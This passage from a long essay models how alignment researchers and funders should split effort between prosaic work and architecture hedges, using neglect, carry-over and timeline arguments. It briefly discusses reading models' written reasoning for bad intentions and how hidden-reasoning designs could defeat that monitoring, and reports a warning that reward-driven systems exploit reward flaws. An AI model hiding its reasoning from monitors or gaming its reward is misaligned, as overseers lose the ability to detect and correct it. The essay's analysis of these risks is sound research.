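where r is the amount of resources other people already put into it. A funder can see part of the field's merit, meaning its importance and tractability, and k stands for that part. The rest, u, is unknown to her. It can be positive or negative, and it averages zero across fields that look equally good to her. The value of one more unit of resources is the slope, (k + u)/r.

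If other people choose fields for reasons unrelated to u, the funder's best estimate of the slope is k/r. Halving r then doubles the expected value of her contribution, so neglect is a strong sign that she should help. If she estimates the merit of two fields at 10 each, and one has 95 people and the other has 5, the next person is worth about 0.1 in the large field and 2 in the small one, 19 times as much.

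If everyone else knows u, shares the funder's values and goes wherever one more person adds most, people will keep moving until (k + u)/r is equal in both fields. A split of 95 to 5 then means that the large field has 19 times the merit of the small one. If the two merits still add up to 20, they are 19 and 1, and the next person is worth 0.2 in either field. The small field has few people because its merit is low, so the funder can't use its neglect to decide where to go. A field with nobody in it is even less promising, because informed people would leave it empty only if the first person there would add less than one more person elsewhere.

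Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the funder, after seeing the split, thinks there is a 50% chance that others are fully informed and a 50% chance that their choices had nothing to do with merit. She then estimates the small field's merit at 5.5 and the large field's at 14.5, which makes the next person worth about seven times as much in the small field as in the large one. If she is 90% sure that others are informed, the next person is worth about twice as much in the small field.

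The same result holds more generally. Let n be neglect, defined as 1/r. When others' choices are unrelated to u, expected marginal value rises with n at a rate of k. When others know something about u, the rate becomes k + E(u) + n × dE(u)/dn, where E(u) is the unknown merit the funder should expect in a field with that much neglect. The last term is negative because more neglected fields probably have less hidden merit. The funder can't fix this by comparing only fields that look equally good to her, because others may know about the merit she can't see.

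The people who pass over architecture hedges study AI for a living and mostly share the funder's aims, so she should take their choice seriously. But 600 people working on the same paradigm did not each choose it independently. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, six organisations employ about 35% of all the FTEs it counts, so a few research directors decided what many of these people would work on. Funding is concentrated too. Among the conference papers on safety, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy and 10 acknowledge the next most common charitable funder.

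Opinions can also spread from person to person. At the 2026 meeting where leaders called talent the main constraint, organisers surveyed the participants about priorities. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and asked them to read memos by prominent figures, then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that the participants had chosen many of the popular memos themselves by voting, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. The dispute was mostly about how to rank the dangers of AI, not about architectures, but the same problem would affect a survey of alignment researchers, whose agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they all learned from the same sources.

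### Reasons other than merit

Commercial demand explains part of the present split. A company that trains its models to follow instructions gets a better product, whether or not this makes superintelligence safer. Nobody can sell a safer version of brain-like AI, because brain-like AI does not exist yet. But demand is still partly related to merit, since companies invest in deep learning because they expect it to keep working, and that expectation is evidence about which architecture they will use.

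Early leaders can also affect a field's size for a long time. One critic of theory argued that the field's founders happened to like abstract thought. If so, agent foundations used to have more people than its merit justified, and part of its decline is a correction. Someone who looked only at the present headcount would wrongly conclude that the field had been neglected.

John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, gave another explanation in a December 2024 "postmortem" of the alignment field. He compared most of its researchers to a drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, though he dropped them somewhere else. He argued that newcomers who try the hardest problems make little visible progress and tend to leave or switch, while those who choose easier problems get results that earn them jobs. He thought some people could make progress on the hard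 problems, especially physicists, who tend to find ways to start on problems that seem intractable to others.

But searching under the light can be a good decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the light, where a search would find them 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark, where a search would find them 10% of the time. The first person to look has an 18% chance of success under the light and 8% in the dark. If she finds nothing under the light, a second search there has only about a 2% chance of success, compared with about 10% in the dark. So Wentworth could be right about where the next researcher should go even if the earlier ones chose sensibly.

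One critic turned the accusation of streetlighting back on non-prosaic work, and on some days was half tempted to apply it to all such work. The critic argued that physicists make progress on hard theories because they can test them, and that string theory shows how long they can argue about a beautiful theory without decisive experiments. Alignment theorists, the critic said, have no such tests, and their mathematics can make a claim about real AI look rigorous when it rests on toy models that leave out everything difficult. The critic also doubted that minds naturally converge on the same concepts, since nobody in 1600 had a correct formal idea of temperature, pressure or entropy.

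A defender of Wentworth answered that researchers who want to find deception inside a model first need to know what deception looks like there. A pattern of activity linked to deceiving people might also appear when the model is only representing someone else's deception. Theory about concepts could help with this in language models and other systems. The defender added that critics who accuse theorists of ignoring language models often don't understand what the theorists are trying to do.

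This exchange supports part of Wentworth's explanation, because visible progress clearly attracts people. But it also shows that some people avoid theory after thinking hard about its merits. A field can be small for both reasons, and in the model only the part of its neglect caused by people following visible progress elsewhere would be a sign that it is undervalued.

In *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), the economists Hugo Hopenhayn and Francesco Squintani show that competing researchers, even well-informed ones, put too much effort into the most rewarding problems, because each ignores how her entry lowers the others' chances of success. In a simplified case, one problem is worth 100 units of credit, many others are worth 10 each, and one person is enough to solve any of them. If everyone working on a problem has an equal chance of getting the credit, ten people will choose the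 best one before anyone prefers another. Together they produce 100 units, but they would produce 190 if nine of them each took a different problem instead.

Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) models a situation closer to an architecture hedge. An inventor can improve a technology that people use now or an alternative that they will use later. By the time they need it, someone else has probably improved on her version, so she earns little from work that made the later improvements possible. Markets therefore invest too little in alternatives. Acemoglu finds that a varied group of researchers partly corrects this, because some will work on an alternative out of interest or belief even when it does not pay.

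Both models describe people who want profit or credit. A graduate student who needs citations in the next three years is in roughly that position, and early work on an obscure architecture may bring her none. A philanthropic funder cares about the eventual benefit instead, so the models give the funder a reason to pay for work the student can't risk doing, but they don't show which obscure alternative is worth funding.

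Researchers leave crowded areas when the results disappoint. Arb Research lists 44 outputs from one year of sparse coding, but its list of critiques includes a report in which a Google DeepMind team described negative results and lowered the method's priority. That team could move to other kinds of interpretability without much retraining, whereas moving to neuroscience or the mathematics of agents would have required far more.

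A small field may also stay small because it lacks people to train newcomers. At MATS, mentors choose their own trainees, so a programme with mostly prosaic mentors will produce mostly prosaic researchers. A field of 600 people growing at 21% a year gains about 126 in a year, while a field of one can add only as many as that person can supervise. A shortage of supervisors is unrelated to the field's importance, but it reduces what the next researcher can achieve, so paying for a supervisor might be worth more than paying for another student.

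Researchers can't rely on competition to make a field grow to its best size. A company whose unit costs would fall as it grew could borrow money, expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals. A research field could in principle raise money to grow in a similar way, but its supporters would have to persuade donors that 50 people would achieve more than ten times as much as five. Donors can rarely check such a claim, so a field with increasing returns could remain tiny for years.

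### Testing whether a field is undervalued

The model suggests a way to use these explanations. Suppose the funder can observe something, d, that makes others value a field less than she does but has nothing to do with the field's merit. The lack of a product to sell might be an example. She can then write neglect as

1/r = f(d) + v,

where f(d) is the neglect she would predict from d alone and v covers all other causes. Expected marginal value rises with f(d) at the full rate, k, just as it would if people had chosen their fields at random. Instead of looking for the emptiest field, she should look for fields whose emptiness she could have predicted without knowing whether they were any good.

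A hedge's advantage from being less crowded can be much smaller if other researchers have already chosen their fields by marginal value. Suppose prosaic alignment has 1,100 people, 500 of whom are there only because companies want better products, and the hedge has five, so the prosaic field is 220 times as crowded. Suppose also that the other 600 prosaic researchers and the five on the hedge chose with perfect information but ignored the 500. Without the company staff, the next person would be equally valuable in either field. With logarithmic returns, adding the company staff cuts the value of the next prosaic researcher to 600/1,100 of what it was, so the next hedge researcher is worth about 1.8 times as much. If the others had allowed for the company staff, the hedge would have no advantage.

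Agent foundations does only moderately well on this test. Its slow results and lack of commercial use would tend to keep the field small. But it also had influential early supporters, and the institute that did most to build it has stopped its technical programme after many years. Some of the people who left probably learned something about how tractable the problems are that outsiders don't know.

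The case for brain-like AI is somewhat better. Byrnes says the majority agree that the algorithms might change but plan as though they won't. If he is right, they haven't considered the hedge and rejected it. But he is describing people he disagrees with, so a funder could check by asking twenty prosaic researchers why they don't work on brain-like AI. If most of them mention jobs, supervisors or never having thought about it, the field is probably undervalued. If they say that nobody can do useful safety work on an algorithm before it exists, she should treat the small field as evidence of low tractability and examine that argument before paying for anyone to join.

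## How likely another architecture is, and how much research carries over

In the example of 1,000 researchers, developers had a 10% chance of adopting the hedges' architecture, and prosaic work would be useless if they did. But Byrnes would put the chance much higher, and many prosaic researchers expect a good part of their work to still be useful if the architecture changes.

### Byrnes's forecast

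Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he notes that its design has to fit in a rather small genome and that evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. He attributes this mostly to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as roughly one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million units. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. If any of them were complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what people do. Nobody has, so at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

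He doesn't expect language models to reach the same capabilities another way. He predicts that they will never, on their own, start a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue, as people can. They get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but offers no obvious way to go far beyond it. Deaf children in Nicaragua, by contrast, developed a sign language with its own grammar, though nobody had taught them one.

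His forecast of what happens next matters as much as the probability does for dividing researchers between paradigms. He guesses that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, developers will need at most about 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two years, to reach superintelligence. One gaming graphics card might be enough to train it. Safety researchers would have little or no chance to study a weaker version, so he wants them to prepare while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant. In 2025 he thought it was probably 5 to 25 years away, though with little confidence.

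The brain is proof that another algorithm exists, but not that language models will fall short before someone finds it. Byrnes states this second premise without defending it. In 2026 he wrote that he had never published a full case for it and didn't plan to, though he had given some of his reasons in scattered posts. Readers who trust his judgement can adopt his probability, but others have no complete argument to check.

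A long critical comment under Byrnes's post mostly disputes the predicted speed. The critic expects developers to have a weaker version of any new paradigm first, combine it with language models, and run it on large computer clusters well before anyone can run it on a gaming card. The critic also argues that a simple core need not mean quick development, because modern language models took many years to build even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch and needed little extra research to go from skilled to superhuman. The critic estimates that this step would still take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

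The value of an early hedge researcher depends on which side of this disagreement is right. Suppose 30 people work on the hedge for ten years, for a total of 300 researcher-years. If the new architecture gives a year's warning, and all 970 prosaic researchers switch to it at half their usual productivity, they add 485 researcher-years. With logarithmic returns, an early hedge researcher goes from being 3.6 times as valuable as a prosaic one to about 1.4 times. If there is no warning, which Byrnes thinks is possible, the ratio stays at 3.6.

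### Progress within deep learning

Twenty-seven researchers called in 2022 for AI research to draw on neuroscience again. They included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. A post on alignment took their paper as a sign that safety research should rely less on the prosaic assumption.

A critic of the post agreed that AGI might well not be a clean extrapolation from current systems, but saw no reason to think this was becoming more likely. The critic argued that simple systems were improving with scale much faster than almost all sceptics had expected, that insights from neuroscience mattered less every year, and that the examples of things models couldn't do were getting strained. The critic also cited a survey of language-processing researchers in which about 17% thought scaling would solve practically any problem, and guessed that the figure had been below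 5% before 2018. But about 83% still disagreed, so the survey was better evidence that support for this view was growing than of how far it would grow.

A defender of the post replied that the paper's authors helped run some of the leading laboratories and could steer them. LeCun has since left Meta to pursue his ideas at his own company, so steering a laboratory may have been harder than the defender thought.

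Deep learning has kept improving. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 solved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when one polynomial map can undo another. A mathematician told the magazine that one could check the answer, but that it would be nice to have an explanation with it.

Byrnes does not think results like this are strong evidence against his view. He argues that mathematicians can usually fit them into concepts they already have, so learning one is more like learning a stranger's name than spending years on a new branch of mathematics. In 72 hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed everything people had learned about chess and Go over centuries, and he sees nothing comparable in language models. The Jacobian conjecture is a poor test of his claim, because mathematicians have not seen the model's reasoning and don't know how it reached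 the answer.

He has also stopped predicting a "plateau". In June 2026 he wrote that chess programs improve with every version but will never take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more. His forecast is therefore compatible with almost any list of solved problems. This makes it hard to refute but also weakens it, and he admits that he finds it tricky to turn into concrete predictions. His company example does provide a test that language models could pass. For a test in the other direction, one commenter proposed that a new paradigm is probably necessary if language models have not more or less automated AI research by 2030 to 2032.

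The amount of data that models need is better evidence for his view. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have done much to reduce the data a system needs to become competent in a new field. He thinks they have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. The usual comparison with people is unfair, though, because a teenager who learns to drive in about thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning about the world.

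### Laboratories that reject language models

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), builds world models, which in his use of the term let an AI system predict the consequences of its own actions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end. AMI has staked $1.03 billion on world models, according to *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026). *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes two more companies with related aims. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known computer scientist, founded World Labs. Louis Castricato started Overworld after quitting his studies at Brown University, where he had come to think that language models offered only applications and no further fundamental research.

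This is little money compared with the trillions of dollars that O'Brien says investors are committing to the leading developers of language models. But funding is a poor guide to probability here, because an approach that needs little money will attract little even if it is likely to work. Byrnes expects the decisive research to be cheap.

World models have had mixed results so far. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that a study LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October 2026 found that a small model with good training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. Tech Times reported in June that earlier papers from LeCun's circle supported his preferred design in theory but also showed that the current models were brittle.

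Even if these companies succeed, their systems may still use deep learning. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay that treats the history of AI as a family tree. All chatbots descend from the transformer, the network design behind language models, which dates from 2017. Modern deep learning is an older ancestor, from about 2010, and neural networks go back to the 1950s. Alexander asks how far back AGI would branch off. He thinks it will very likely use a neural network, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. By his account, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning without language models, while another sceptic, Gary Marcus, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. A bet on LeCun's company is therefore mostly a bet against language models, and only weak evidence for the more distant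 paradigm that Byrnes expects.

### How soon a new paradigm might come

Alexander estimates the timing with Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so an equally large advance should take another nine, and one as large as deep learning should take another sixteen. His numbers match a formula in which the chance of such an advance within t years is t ÷ (T + t). The formula gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within about five. The table applies the formula to other periods.

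| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as large as the transformer | Chance of an advance as large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 56% |

The rule uses no information about AI except two dates. Alexander thinks it probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. More importantly for hedging, the rule estimates when someone will invent a new paradigm, but developers might still reach superintelligence with the old one. He expects the leading companies to avoid the risk of switching while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and then continue from where language models left off.

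The chance that superintelligence will use another architecture therefore depends on when it arrives. Someone who expects it within two years should put that chance well below the figure in the first row of the table, while someone who expects it in 2046 could reasonably put the chance of a change as large as the transformer above one half. In Alexander's scenario, the same companies would also probably adopt the new paradigm and keep many of their tools and safety teams.

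### Adding carry-over to the model

Suppose a fraction c of prosaic work would still be useful under the hedge's architecture. In the 970 to 30 example, that architecture would then have the benefit of 30 + 970c researchers. With logarithmic returns, the next hedge researcher is worth

0.1 ÷ (30 + 970c).

The next prosaic researcher now adds something under either architecture, and is worth

0.9 ÷ 970 + 0.1c ÷ (30 + 970c).

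If c is 0.3, the hedge's architecture has the equivalent of 321 researchers instead of 30. The next hedge researcher is then worth about 0.0003 and the next prosaic one about 0.0010, so the hedge's 3.6-fold advantage becomes a disadvantage of more than three to one.

| Carry-over (c) | Value of next hedge researcher ÷ next prosaic researcher | Best division (prosaic / hedge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 900 / 100 |
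| 0.02 | 2.1 | 918 / 82 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 947 / 53 |
| 0.07 | 1.0 | 968 / 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1,000 / 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1,000 / 0 |

The hedge loses its advantage when c is only about 0.07 because prosaic alignment is so much larger. Seven per cent of its 970 researchers is 68 people, more than twice the hedge's own staff. Setting the two values equal shows that the best number of prosaic researchers is 900 ÷ (1 − c). Once c reaches 0.1, which is also the probability of the hedge's architecture, the hedge should have no researchers. In general, a hedge on this curve should get researchers only if the probability of its architecture exceeds the fraction of prosaic work that carries over to it.

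That condition is demanding, but it assumes that carried-over work can replace any of the hedge's own work. Suppose instead that 30% of the alignment problem for brain-like AI is identical to the problem for deep learning, and the other 70% has nothing in common with it. Only the hedge's 30 researchers then make progress on that 70%, however many people study the shared part. The next hedge researcher is worth 0.07 ÷ 30, about 2.4 times as much as the next prosaic one, and the best division is 930 prosaic researchers to 70 hedge researchers.

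So a carry-over of 30% can make the next hedge researcher worth either 0.3 or 2.4 times the next prosaic one. A funder should therefore ask hedge researchers which of their problems prosaic work will never address, and fund those. For brain-like AI, prosaic work might also produce methods for testing a system in isolation, but it probably won't cover the design of drives that make a machine care about people.

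Carry-over also affects which probabilities are relevant. A funder might give a new paradigm a 30% chance. If prosaic work would be useless for that paradigm and all 30 hedge researchers were preparing for it, one more hedge researcher would be worth about 14 times as much as one more prosaic researcher. But 25 of the 30 percentage points might belong to new designs within deep learning, which would inherit a fixed share of prosaic work and have no hedge researchers of their own. The other five would belong to brain-like AI, which would inherit nothing and have all 30 hedge researchers. Because the inherited share is fixed, one more prosaic researcher increases the inherited effort by the same percentage as prosaic effort itself. If returns are logarithmic, equal percentage increases are equally valuable, so the 25 points can be added to the 70 for today's designs. One more hedge researcher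 is then worth only 1.7 times as much as one more prosaic researcher. A funder who treats LeCun's success as evidence for a new paradigm, and then applies Byrnes's view of carry-over to that paradigm, will greatly overestimate the value of a hedge.

### What is known about transfer

Nobody has measured c. Christiano expected developers to keep many of their present techniques even if AGI needed a new idea, and Alexander's family tree gives this some support. But safety methods may not carry over even between designs with a shared ancestor, because they often depend on details that a new design could change.

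Monitoring a model's written reasoning is an example. Many language models write notes before they answer, and safety researchers can read these for signs of bad intentions. The notes are readable partly because a transformer has to carry long chains of reasoning forward as text. Developers are increasingly using reinforcement learning, which gives them a reason to prefer designs that keep the reasoning in hidden numbers. In a 2026 discussion, one commenter thought the incentives would favor such designs by 2032 at the latest, and that plans relying on readable notes were doomed in the medium to long term. Others were less sure. If the commenter is right, this method could stop working even if developers keep using deep learning.

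Training from human feedback has lasted better. In 2017, Christiano and others used it to teach simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and in 2022 it helped turn language models into chatbots. The method still worked after a large change in what the systems did and how developers built them. But both kinds of system were neural networks, so this is evidence only that methods carry over between branches of deep learning.

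Byrnes is probably the best-informed source on how much research carries over to brain-like AI, and he finds the literature on aligning and controlling language models mostly inapplicable to his work. He skims it just enough to know what he is missing. One reason it fits poorly is that brain-like AI would keep learning after its developers had tested it, so it could lack a dangerous skill during testing and later learn it on its own. His experience suggests that c is low for the architecture he has in mind. But he studies the problems that he thinks are special to that architecture, and someone building a whole safety programme for it, including secure computers and a testing team, would probably find more to borrow.

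Work can also carry over from the hedge to prosaic alignment. Byrnes notes that pessimists about language models often expect future versions to acquire the same traits he fears in brain-like AI. He warns that if training makes a machine fully pursue its reward, the machine will exploit every flaw in that reward, and if training stops early, nobody knows what the machine will pursue instead. This problem arises wherever developers use reinforcement learning, so his work on it could help prosaic researchers too.

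Wentworth expects most of the foundational progress that matters to come from solving subproblems that block many different approaches at once. His work on abstraction began with questions about agents in general, but he thinks it could also help people build tools for interpreting neural networks. He doubts that theoretical work, such as work on defining agency, will generalise if it doesn't remove an obstacle that several approaches share.

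### When theory helps prosaic alignment

The model can include transfer in this direction. Suppose the 30 people outside prosaic alignment are theorists, and each does a fraction d as much for the alignment of deep learning as a prosaic researcher would. Prosaic alignment then has the equivalent of 970 + 30d researchers, and the next theorist is worth

0.9d ÷ (970 + 30d) + 0.1 ÷ (30 + 970c).

If c is 0.3 and d is zero, the next theorist is worth 0.3 times as much as the next prosaic researcher, as before. The ratio rises to only 0.4 at a d of 0.1, and to about 0.8 at a d of 0.5. A theorist becomes the better choice at a d of about 0.76, where she is three-quarters as useful to prosaic alignment as someone who works on it directly, which is a high threshold for people who chose to work on something else.

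The next theorist is worth much more if theory solves problems that prosaic researchers neglect. Suppose shared subproblems of the kind Wentworth describes make up a tenth of alignment under every architecture, only the 30 theorists study them, and nothing else carries over. The next theorist is then worth 0.1 ÷ 30, the same as the next hedge researcher in the original example and about four times as much as the next prosaic researcher. She is also useful whichever architecture developers choose, so nobody has to settle the dispute with Byrnes before hiring her. The funder does need to know whether the subproblem is really blocking prosaic work, and could ask prosaic researchers what they would do with a solution.

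### Early deadlines

Some research helps only if there is time to finish it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for scenarios in which human-level AI arrives by 2035 with work for scenarios in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. He argued that the early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability suggests, because fewer people will get the chance to work on them.

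With logarithmic returns, he valued extra work on each scenario at

p × n ÷ r,

where p is the scenario's probability, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total effort that the problem will have received by the deadline. He collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By the median answers, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and late AI would receive ten times as much work in all. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work for the early scenario was about three times as valuable.

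A second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, reversed the ranking. Extra work on the early scenario was worth about two-thirds as much as extra work on the late one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. The individual estimates also varied widely. For the total amount of work, the ratio between late and early AI ranged from 1.4 to 30.

He added that an early deadline may justify making assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive, so that researchers solve at least some cases, whereas more time favours a comprehensive approach. This is an argument for prosaic alignment if the deadline is close, and the early scenarios from 2015 run only to 2035.

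The chance that superintelligence comes early also lowers the weight a hedge should get. As in Christiano's timing argument, each hour of work counts for more in that case, and early superintelligence is less likely to use another architecture.

The reason someone has short timelines matters here. A forecaster who expects superintelligence by 2029 because language models are improving so fast already thinks another architecture is unlikely to come first. If Byrnes expected the same date because of, say, a sudden discovery about the cortex, the short timeline would make the hedge more urgent for him. He doesn't think it matters much whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away, since people should prepare for both.

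### Research that takes serial years

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 research agenda, worries about a different limit, the work that adding researchers can't speed up. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away and something brings it two years closer, there isn't enough time for the 25-year pieces, and humanity fails even if researchers finish the other 900 person-years.

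Soares thinks observation of existing models can be done mostly in parallel, because many people can run experiments at once. He considers theory more serial. As he reads the history of science, researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, a younger generation learns the techniques, and some of its members then find better concepts. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he doubts five years would be enough, no matter how many talented people join when AGI looks close.

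This is a good reason to fund theory before prosaic work when both will eventually be necessary and there is plenty of time. A funder can hire more experimenters later, but she can't recover the years in which nobody developed the concepts. It is a much weaker reason when time is short. A theory that needs ten more years will come too late if superintelligence arrives in five. If a funder sees a 25% chance of having ten years, the theorist's original 3.6-fold advantage falls to 0.9, before accounting for carry-over. Soares himself would like many more people to work on foundations, but he is too pessimistic about the work to want everyone to do it.

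Some researchers are already adjusting their plans. One who had bet against rapid progress conceded in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored surprisingly well. The researcher now thought very short timelines more likely than not, and planned to move to work that would produce results sooner. This is sensible for one person, but if every theorist did the same, nobody would be ready if progress slowed. It might be worth keeping a few people on ten-year projects for that possibility alone, unless AI systems can soon do their research for them.

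Slowing AI development would add serial time directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and researching safety. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the total risk. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, and doing most of that research early, lowers the chance to 51%.

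Gan's model has only one kind of safety knowledge, so it can't show which paradigm should get the computing power. It supports doing safety research early, and it shows that a slowdown helps by giving knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives. However, a slowdown also exposes people to each dangerous system for longer. Gan limits the delay to 12 months, in case a rival overtakes the laboratory, so the whole period lasts at most 30 months. Prosaic researchers could run many short experiments in that time, but theorists would need to have developed most of their concepts beforehand.

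## Why individuals, funders and whole communities face different choices

A researcher who joins a community of 1,000 barely changes how crowded any paradigm is, so she can choose one by asking what one more person would add to it. A funder paying for 200 researchers can't do this, because adding that many will change how much each further person would add.

In the invented community, 970 people work on prosaic alignment and 30 on hedges, with odds of 90 to 10, logarithmic returns and no carry-over. The next hedge researcher is worth 3.6 times the next prosaic one. If the funder multiplied that hedge researcher's value by 200, she would overestimate what 200 of them would achieve by a factor of more than three. Her best plan is to hire 110 people for prosaic alignment and 90 for hedges, bringing the totals to 1,080 and 120. Hiring all 200 for hedges would achieve 87% as much as that plan,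 and hiring them all for prosaic alignment would achieve 72% as much.

In an essay on how communities should set priorities, Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit call these two situations marginal and total allocation. A lone donor to global health faces marginal allocation, where only the present slope of the return curve matters. A government dividing its resources among measures against a pandemic faces total allocation, so it has to understand the whole curve.

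Large funders also have to consider how other funders will react. Suppose that for every two hedge researchers the funder hires, another funder moves one of its own from hedges to prosaic work. Every two hires then add one hedge researcher and one prosaic researcher overall, so a hedge hire is worth 2.3 times a prosaic hire instead of 3.6 times. Her grants could also have the opposite effect by persuading other funders that the hedge is respectable.

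### When everyone reacts at once

Individuals run into the same problem when many of them act on the same advice. Suppose 200 prosaic researchers read that hedges are short of people and all switch in the same month, when only 70 should have. The community now has 770 people on prosaic alignment and 230 on hedges, and the next prosaic researcher is worth 2.7 times the next hedge researcher. The community is slightly worse off than if nobody had moved, although each of the 200 reasoned correctly from the right figures for one person acting alone.

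They could avoid this by moving one at a time and updating a public count. If that is impractical, each of the 970 could switch with a probability of about 7%. On average 70 would move, and the number would usually fall between 54 and 86. Few people would choose a career by lottery, but differences in skill can also limit how many move, because they give some people more reason to switch than others.

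Who has already committed also matters. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) imagine three linguists who hear that someone has found Stone Age symbols in an Australian cave. Whoever decodes them first gets a reward worth 20 units. Alice is twice as capable as Bob, and Carol is slightly less capable than Bob. Each must spend 4 units to start and give up other work while trying.

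If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect to gain 6 units and Bob 1, and Carol would lose about 0.8 by joining them. But if Carol commits before Bob does, she can expect a small gain, and Bob should stay out instead. Both outcomes are stable. Bergstrom and colleagues consider the first more plausible, because Carol would lose more than Bob from entering by mistake.

The example also shows how self-interest can lead too many people to work on one problem. Alice would gain 11 units if she worked alone, while she and Bob together gain only 7. But Bob's entry cuts the expected time to a solution by a third, so whether his effort is wasteful depends on how much everyone else values speed. In alignment, a solution that arrives after developers have deployed the system may be worth very little, so some duplication is easier to justify than with cave symbols.

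### What is best for each scientist and for the community

These people failed to coordinate even though each paid attention to what the others were doing. Kitcher was interested in scientists who ignore each other's choices. In his example, chemists all chose X-ray photographs, the better method for any one of them, but only toy models could have revealed the molecule's structure.

Kitcher called this a discrepancy between individual and collective rationality. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) illustrates it with two rival theories that have a 70% and a 30% chance of leading to the structure of DNA. If every scientist picks the more probable theory, the community accepts a 30% risk of never finding the structure.

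In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, and nearly all geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept working on it. Kitcher thought that du Toit may have been unreasonable to believe the theory on the evidence of the time, but that geology was better off because he did.

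A community could ask for volunteers to work on the less promising method, but Kitcher noticed that selfish motives might work just as well. He imagines a second group of chemists who care only about winning a prize for discovering the structure. If a method works, each person using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, and she will switch if the other method would give her a better chance.

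If both methods have plenty of workers, each is close to its full potential. The chemists then divide themselves in proportion to the methods' chances without a planner, because at that point nobody gains by switching. Suppose 1,000 prize-seeking researchers choose between methods with chances of 60% and 40%, and both methods follow the faster of the two saturating curves considered earlier, where a field needs about 69 people to reach half of its potential. The researchers settle at roughly 600 and 400, which gives a 99.1% chance of success. The best possible division gives 99.3%, and putting everybody on the more likely method gives 60%.

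Prizes do much less for an unlikely hedge. At odds of 90 to 10 on the same curve, only about 18 of the 1,000 prize-seekers would work on the hedge, although the best number is 390. Even with 100 people, the hedge would be well short of its potential, so each of them would have a worse chance of the prize than a prosaic researcher, and most would leave. With only 18, the overall chance of success would be about 92%, barely above the 90% with no hedge. Kitcher's result holds only if the less likely method is not too unlikely, which rules out many of the cases where a hedge seems most neglected.

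Real science has a prize of this kind in the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of dividing researchers among programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, writes that a scientist who wants credit has to consider both whether a project will succeed and whether she will finish it first, which draws her towards promising projects but away from crowded ones.

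Strevens argues that the priority rule works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. That is partly true of alignment. A method for making a given kind of system safe needs to be invented only once, but other people have to check that it works before anyone relies on it. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages such checks, because those who come second get little or nothing.

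The delay is a bigger obstacle for hedges. Kitcher's chemists collect the prize when their method works, but someone who solves a problem in brain-like AI safety may wait twenty years to learn whether developers will ever need the solution. A funder who wanted to use credit or prizes to draw people into a hedge would have to reward progress long before then, and would need a way to recognise it.

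### What researchers can see

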